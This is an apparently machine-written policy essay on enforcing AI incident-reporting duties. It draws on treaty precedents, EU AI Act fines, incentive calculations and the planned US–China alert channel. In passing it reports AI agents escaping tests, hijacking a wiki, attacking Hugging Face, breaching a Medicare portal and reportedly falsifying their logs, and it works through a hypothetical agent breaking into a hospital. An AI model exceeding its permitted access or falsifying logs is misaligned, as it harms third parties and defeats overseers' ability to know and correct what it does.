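In 1997 Cuba used the consultation procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention to accuse the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The parties met that August. In December the chairman reported that they had not reached a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technical. A dispute over an AI agent's logs could easily end the same way. Consultation is more useful when a government has made an honest mistake, such as leaving a developer's report unread, and can admit it with little harm to itself.

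Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, were slow to report their data at first. A standing committee of ten countries examines possible breaches, but it can only discuss a case, publicise it and make recommendations to the full meeting of the parties (Victor, 1996, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*). In its first years the committee summoned 16 countries that had persistently failed to send data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data or sent it shortly beforehand.

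Reporting under the Montreal Protocol is now almost complete. In November 2025 the parties publicly named four countries that had not sent their 2024 data. By the following July all but Armenia had sent it, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (2026). Embarrassment was one cause, but Victor thinks that money for collecting data did more than the committee to improve reporting by developing countries.

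An AI convention could copy how this committee learns that a country has not replied. Mali had until 29 October 2025 to provide a clarification. According to UNEP Ozone Secretariat records, the secretariat informed the committee when Mali missed the deadline, so no other country had to accuse it. An AI secretariat could do the same when a home state fails to answer a request to match the traces of an intrusion. The convention's committee would then need to establish only that the state had not replied.

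A committee can also find against a powerful state. The parties to the ozone treaty declared Russia in breach in 1996, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat records, and Russia could not use its Security Council veto to stop them. But Russia had raised its own difficulties with the committee the year before, and it wanted international funding that depended on the committee's approval. A government hiding an AI incident would not report itself, and the United States would not need such funding.

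### What North Korea had to lose

The ozone treaty's members can suspend a country's rights under it, and they first used this power in November 2025, against North Korea. Five years earlier, they had found that the country was exceeding its limits on HCFCs, refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and had accepted its plan to comply by 2023. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* records that North Korea exceeded its 2021 production target by only 0.01 tonnes, weighted by the damage the gases do, but produced 24.77 tonnes in 2023 after promising to produce none. The treaty's committee repeatedly asked for an explanation of the 2021 figures, and the members warned three times that they might cut off trade. They then suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members until it complies.

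The suspension has achieved nothing so far. No member had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, so the country lost little except some small exports of its own. North Korea called the measure wholly unacceptable and blamed a lack of foreign aid, which UN sanctions had stopped. By July 2026 it had not sent its data for 2025, and the committee was considering an outside mediator and an online workshop.

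Threatening to withdraw a benefit can work while the country still receives it. Victor reports that a threat to withdraw Mauritania's funding over missing data had almost immediate results. The ozone fund had approved $22.9 million for North Korea, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*. After sanctions ended the projects, the other parties could no longer use that money as leverage.

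North Korea had also reported the excess production itself, and the other members used its figures to prove the breach. A government that hides an AI incident supplies no such figures.

Advanced chips would be a more valuable benefit to withhold. Belfield proposes that only states whose AI regulation passes international certification should be allowed to import them. A convention could add honest reporting to the conditions. This would be a serious threat to Brazil or India, but the United States and its allies control much of the supply and are unlikely to cut themselves off. China has less to lose because it already faces American export controls.

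### Countermeasures, courts and the Security Council

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state meet its obligations. For example, the injured state might suspend part of a trade or aviation agreement. The International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility require the injured state to demand compliance first and, except in urgent cases, to offer to negotiate. The countermeasure cannot involve force, and it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

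Countermeasures can work quickly. In May 1978 French police surrounded a Pan Am aircraft in Paris and sent it back to London, because France objected to the airline switching to a smaller plane on the way. The United States threatened to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The day before the ban was to start, the two governments agreed to arbitrate. That December the arbitrators ruled that Pan Am had the right to switch planes and that the American threat was lawful.

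Countermeasures are the most realistic legal remedy against a great power because no veto or opt-out prevents a state from using them. But if the home state turns out to have had no duty to report the incident, the countermeasure itself breaches international law. That risk is serious when the developer holds the evidence. A small country may also suffer more than its opponent from suspending an agreement.

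A court can settle such doubts only if both states have accepted its authority, and the winning state may still get little. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain over the minefield, but Albania did not agree to settle until 1992. Nicaragua brought a case against the United States in 1984. The United States stopped taking part, lost in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

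Iran's nuclear programme shows what the Security Council can do about a failure to report. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA investigated, and in September 2005 its board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing many times to report nuclear material and activities. The board referred the case to the council in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. Iran kept expanding its enrichment for years. It accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal, after much heavier American and European sanctions on its oil and banks. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025. The referral added pressure, but it came far too late to serve the purpose of an early warning.

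The council could not do even this much to the United States or China, because each of its five permanent members can veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. A state can also block a court case by opting out of binding dispute settlement, as both countries did under the nuclear notification convention. Drafters could forbid opt-outs in an AI convention, but then both countries would probably refuse to join, and the convention would cover few frontier developers. A referral to the council could succeed against a developer's home state that has no veto, if no permanent member chose to protect it.

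### The EU's power to fine developers

The veto can't block fines on developers, because a government imposes them under its own law. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

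| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | Requests for information; no known fine |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, through the courts | No known fine |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general, through the courts | Not yet in force |

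The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. But the European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for refusing a request for information or answering it incompletely or misleadingly, so the Commission can punish a company for not answering its questions without first proving that an incident took place. California's law also covers failure to report, but its $1 million penalty is small compared with the several hundred million euros a company could owe the EU.

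A fine takes time to impose. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in most cases. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner by keeping a model off the market based on a provisional finding of a breach. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

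WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those fail. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the October 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the rules' first test. The Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November.

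Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a duty to report is weak when it depends on the company noticing the incident first. A larger fine would fix this only if the law also punished companies for failing to look for incidents.

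In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article cited anonymous sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Any fine would probably lead to a dispute over whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the law's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that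 the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

### Where market access stops working

American developers have a reason to answer European regulators even without a treaty, because they want European customers. According to *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative there to deal with the regulator, which gives officials someone to question.

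The Commission has already used another law, the Digital Services Act, in this way. In December 2025 it fined the American social network X €120 million over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and the design of its interface (The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*). The decision came two years after the Commission opened formal proceedings. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the country. Bloomberg expects that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would also increase tension with Washington. A home state that sees a fine as an attack may become less willing to pass on warnings, so the fine could weaken the convention even if it improves one company's reporting.

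Few other markets are as valuable as the EU's. If New Zealand threatened a similar fine, a developer might stop selling there, and New Zealanders would lose the service without learning any more about its incidents. The threat also fails against a military laboratory or any developer with no customers in the country making it. If thousands of European businesses depended on a model, even the EU would hesitate to withdraw it over a late report.

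Smaller countries could get around this by acting together. If twenty of them adopted the same reporting duty and agreed to exclude any developer that broke it, a developer would lose much more by leaving. They could write this into a convention without the consent of the United States or China. They would still need to agree on when a developer had broken the duty, and each would be tempted to let the others enforce it.

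### Court orders, chips and public contracts

A court can order a developer to stop using a model, but that remedy suits dangerous models better than late reports. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let only the Commerce Department ask for such an order. According to Baker Botts, the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. Hiding an incident would not meet that test. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause development, but only when the risks are unacceptable.

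Belfield suggests that governments could make a company's access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on obeying domestic rules. In principle, a regulator could then refuse new chips to a developer that had hidden an incident. The threat would matter most to a company about to build a data centre and least to one that had just finished. A cloud provider could suspend a developer's access sooner, but some developers run their own data centres, and a sudden suspension could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

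Public contracts are an easier place to start. The Pentagon already requires many of its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and a government could add AI incidents to its standard terms without a new law. It would only have to prove a breach of contract. The threat to cancel a contract is weaker when the developer's model is much better than the alternatives, and it doesn't affect companies that don't sell to governments.

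### Penalties that discourage reports

A penalty for the incident and a penalty for hiding it have opposite effects on reporting. In the earlier illustration, a developer loses 10 by reporting, and the detection probability is 0.23. If we leave out the value of future warnings, fear of punishment makes the developer report only if it would lose at least 10 ÷ 0.23, or about 43, from being exposed.

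Suppose a regulator then adds a fine of 5 for the incident itself, whether the developer reports it or somebody else discovers it. A developer that reports now loses 15 for certain, while one that stays silent pays the fine only if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is 0.23, the total loss from being caught must rise to 15 ÷ 0.23, or about 65, before reporting is the better choice. The fine may encourage the developer to run safer tests, but it makes hiding more attractive after an incident.

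Protecting developers that report promptly has the reverse effect. If protection cuts the cost of reporting from 10 to 5, a loss of about 22 is enough.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Loss needed if p = 0.23 | Loss needed if p = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine for the incident | 10 | 43 | 143 |
| Fine of 5 for the incident | 15 | 65 | 214 |
| Protection for prompt reporters | 5 | 22 | 71 |

The last column represents an incident that only a few staff know about, for which the necessary loss is still high even with protection.

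A heavy penalty for silence can also discourage reporting once the deadline has passed. A developer that reports on day four when the limit was three may face the same fine as one that never reports, so it may decide to stay silent. The penalty should therefore rise with the length of the delay and stay well below the maximum for any developer that reports before being asked. The EU's rules allow for this, since the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. However, they do not expressly promise a reduction for reporting promptly, and a company's lawyers would want that promise in writing.

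Critics can fairly object that such protection excuses negligence. OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and it would be hard to tell Hugging Face that a quick report should settle the matter. Complete immunity might also lead developers to spend less on preventing incidents, because they could avoid the consequences by reporting them afterwards.

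A regulator cannot punish negligence it never hears about, and other developers cannot learn from it. If the regulator reduces fines for developers that report incidents they would otherwise have hidden, it loses little money, since it would seldom have collected those fines.

The protection can also be narrow. American aviation rules deny it to pilots whose violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident, and to those with another violation in the previous five years. An AI rule could exclude reckless tests, false reports and repeated failures with the same cause. It should still let victims claim compensation, which would give developers a reason to prevent incidents but make reporting more costly than if claims were barred. Under such a rule, a developer that reported a first, honest mistake within three days would avoid the fine but still pay for the damage.

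Competition law has a stronger version for secrets that several companies share. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution. After the Justice Department made this immunity more certain in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. When one faulty test environment affects several developers, a similar rule would give each a reason to report first.

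States would need a different kind of protection. The parties could promise not to restrict a country's AI services merely because it had reported an incident, unless the restriction helped to contain the danger. The health regulations limit travel bans in a similar way, but governments ignored that limit when South Africa reported Omicron. The promise might hold better if any emergency restriction expired on a fixed date, because a government would then have to justify renewing it after the first alarm had passed.

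## The planned US–China alert channel as a test

No treaty yet obliges governments to warn one another of AI incidents. The closest arrangement is the alert channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. A duty to warn that worked between those two countries would cover most frontier developers. In early December, however, the channel's public terms were still only a few sentences in two government statements and an American speech.

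### What the two governments have announced

The first formal talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, in May 2024, produced no concrete result, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two presidents agreed to new talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua published the Chinese announcement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides wanted different things from the new talks. Quartz reported in July that China sought technical rather than political talks, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

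On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, in which the White House also promised another round of talks "by November 2026". China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day, but its version covers "AI incidents" and puts the talks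 "in November". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The difference is harmless in a press statement but could matter in a binding text. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so a government could argue that an agent built by one of its developers was not superintelligent.

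Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel on 10 November. Each country could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

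Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, and neither account gives new terms for the alert channel.

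It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 21 November, said both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The terms a judge would look for

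| Part of the draft | Status | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| A channel | Agreed | Both governments say they will establish one |
| Trigger | Agreed in one undefined word | Both texts cover "incidents"; Bessent adds that they must be serious and involve the notifying country's own models |
| Deadline | Stated by the United States | Swift notice, with no number of hours |
| Named offices | Missing | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks, but neither side has said who will staff the channel |
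| Duties on companies | Missing | Neither government's announcement of the channel mentions developers |
| Duty to answer questions | Missing | Nothing |
| Checks on silence | Missing | Nothing |
| Consequences | Raised unofficially on the Chinese side | One anonymous source wants rules for a failure to report |

A judge could not find either country in breach of the planned US–China alert arrangement. It specifies much less than the 1986 nuclear convention, which at least lists what a report must contain and requires contact points to be available at all hours.

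Bessent's wording has the advantage of tying notification to a country's models rather than its territory, so the United States would have to report an American model that went wrong in a Norwegian data centre. But it is hard to say whose model is involved when an American company runs a copy of a Chinese open-weight system, and China may not accept the wording.

The experts who have suggested a trigger disagree about how early it should apply. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects the trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both spoke to the US government broadcaster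 VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Triolo's trigger would be easier to enforce, but Chan's would produce fewer notices.

The comment on consequences comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its source, a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side, wanted the November meeting to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and how to deal with a failure to report. The source also wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The remark is anonymous and commits nobody, but it suggests that some Chinese officials want reporting rules as well as a phone line.

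Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report to them. The United States has no federal law requiring this, and Lee and Hedlin, writing in Project Syndicate, describe Chinese supervision as split between several agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can test models, set thresholds and order a follow-up, an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

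China's commerce ministry said the September session took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gave the negotiators regular meetings and senior attention, but it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Meanwhile, the officials designing a reporting process for American companies work for the Super Intelligence Force, not for Bessent's Treasury, so someone will have to connect the two.

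### What each side would accept

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He had already said, after the Washington summit, that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. A duty to report incidents would not limit what American companies build, so he could accept one and still oppose global regulation. He would find it harder to accept the domestic law that such a duty requires.

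China says it wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, alongside its talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Its experts have rejected American calls to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, the government adviser Gao Wen said that development came before everything else. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute on AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Neither man negotiates for Beijing, but Gong's proposal shows that someone can oppose a slowdown and still support mandatory reporting.

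Several analysts want a modest channel first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends exchanging methods for a short list of technical risks and leaving "red lines" until the two sides trust each other more. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks an alert system needs no trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for California's Institute for Security and Technology, recommends that Washington and Beijing form a habit of talking before they need it. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

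Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively. He also notes that the plan leaves out private companies, which would hold most of the information. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides can protect the sensitive details they share. Relations are already tense. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with their government's knowledge, and in November the US government restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in rented computers.

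### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record in emergencies. Washington and Beijing agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until almost a week later. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent about half a day trying to get senior officials to respond.

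The US and Chinese armed forces have had their own line since 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The line worked, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

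A call did get through in October 2020, when General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, telephoned General Li Zuocheng after seeing intelligence that China feared a US attack. Milley told him that none was coming. Austin, by contrast, was calling about something US forces had just done to China.

Routine talks have also stopped for political reasons. China cancelled the two navies' safety meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the meetings resumed only in 2024. The talks now seem to be working again. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports a meeting in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and a separate session on crisis communication earlier that month. In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crises, according to AP's *China and the US agree to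 set up a new AI safety channel*.

An AI alert could avoid part of this problem if it were a written message. A minister can refuse a telephone call, and a duty officer may be afraid to take one without instructions. A written notice would still arrive, and its recipient could act on it before senior officials had decided how to react. The two governments could agree to have a computer acknowledge each message automatically, so that the sender knows it has arrived.

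### An agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose that an American developer tests an agent by asking it to break into an imaginary hospital. By mistake, the test has a working internet connection, and the agent enters the network of a real hospital in Chengdu. It changes an administrator's password, which locks staff out of scans and test results. This timeline assumes much better monitoring than most developers showed in 2026:

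| Time after entry | What happens | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets in at 2 a.m. local time | Nobody knows |
| 6 hours | Staff cannot open scans and send emergency patients elsewhere | The hospital knows that something has failed |
| 10 hours | The hospital reports an attack | Chinese officials know of the attack but not the attacker |
| 20 hours | Investigators trace the traffic to an American cloud company | Chinese officials suspect criminals or an American agency |
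| 30 hours | An automated search of the logs flags the agent, and the developer stops the test | A few employees know that the agent reached the internet |
| 36 hours | Staff confirm that the target was real | The developer knows what it has done |
| 40 hours | The developer tells the US government | Officials know which company is responsible |
| 48 hours | The United States sends a short notice | Both governments know |
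| Day 4 | The hospital restores its systems with the developer's help | Both governments know how the agent got in |
| Day 14 | The United States sends a full report | China can compare it with the hospital's records |

China has the first chance to make contact, at hour 20. By asking Washington about the traffic, it might stop the attack sooner and learn whether other hospitals are in danger. But China would also reveal how far its investigators had got, and would alert the attackers if they were an American agency. As Bessent describes the channel, it carries notices about a country's own models, so China would have no clear right to an answer. Adding a right to ask and a duty to reply within a few hours could bring first contact forward by more than a day.

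The developer can warn the hospital at hour 36, and the danger to patients is a strong reason to do so at once. Its lawyers might still want to wait, because a warning would give the hospital evidence for a claim against the developer.

At hour 40, Washington has to decide whether to send a notice. Doing so would let it explain the attack before China retaliates or makes a public accusation, but it would also have to admit that an American company disabled a hospital and tell a rival something about what the model can do. Silence is riskier because Chinese investigators already have the traffic records. If that raises the detection probability from the earlier 0.23 to 0.6, the loss needed to make reporting the better choice falls from 43 to 17. Officials would also have to spend some of those eight hours checking that no American agency was in the same network, because a false assurance would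 be worse than a late one.

Beijing could treat the notice as an admission that the United States attacked a hospital, and publish it or demand compensation. An official reading the message during a crisis may not distinguish a company's conduct from the state's, so the two sides should agree beforehand on a standard sentence stating that the sender of a notice does not accept legal responsibility by sending it.

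More dangerously, Chinese officials could misread the notice as a cover story, suspecting that an American agency had attacked a hospital and then blamed a test that had gone wrong. They wouldn't find this far-fetched, because China has publicly accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into one of its universities and its national time service. A text from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but said neither capital has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not an attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

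The notice can include exact times, network addresses and account names, which Chinese investigators can compare with the hospital's logs. A match would prove that the sender knows who broke in, but not that the break-in was accidental, because an intelligence agency would know the same details. The developer's logs might not show whether the break-in was accidental either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly tried to falsify theirs.

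China's judgement would therefore depend partly on how the United States had behaved before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials begin with a 30% suspicion that the attack was deliberate. They expect Washington to send an honest notice after 60% of accidents and a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. When a notice arrives, their suspicion should fall to:

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.125

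| Share of accidents that China expects the US to report | Suspicion after a notice | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 90% | 9% | 77% |

In the first row, a notice changes nothing because a false one is as likely as an honest one. A habit of reporting small accidents makes a notice about a large one more believable, which supports Kelly and colleagues' argument. It also makes silence look worse, which is risky when the developer simply hasn't noticed anything yet. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal. If discovery took that long here, the Chinese investigators who traced the traffic at hour 20 would have had weeks to conclude that it was an attack. An early reply of "we don't know yet, and we are asking our developers" would be useful, but China would have to ask first.

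The same steps would apply if a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's systems. However, officials in Beijing might need special permission before explaining how the agent got in, because China limits the sharing of information about software flaws.

### Countries outside the channel

A channel between the US and China would not have helped Australia in 2026, because neither country would have had a duty to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. The channel also leaves out developers based elsewhere and countries that only host the servers. Even a member government would probably not report a theft of model weights through the channel if it suspected the other member.

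The separate understanding on military AI doesn't fill these gaps. It concerns who makes decisions rather than who reports accidents, and neither government has said how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A multilateral convention could give every party a contact point and let a secretariat pass a notice to every state at risk, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear accidents. If it also copied the World Health Organization's power to ask about unofficial reports, a small country could raise a suspicion without confronting Washington or Beijing alone. Some proposals go much further. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty with powers to pause development. Chan thinks even an arms control treaty between the two leading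 powers is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue in August 2025. They assess evidence and discuss policy, but neither was set up to receive urgent warnings. A UN incident office could start with a shared contact list and a standard form, which would cost little and regulate nobody. Trump might still object. A notice sent to more than 190 governments is also much more likely to leak than one sent to a single rival, so states would have a reason to share less.

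The United States and China could extend their own channel without waiting for the United Nations. Each could promise to send the same short notice to any third country that an incident affects, and publish the form so that other governments could adopt it. Australia would still depend on the goodwill of the United States, but it would know what to expect and where the message should arrive.
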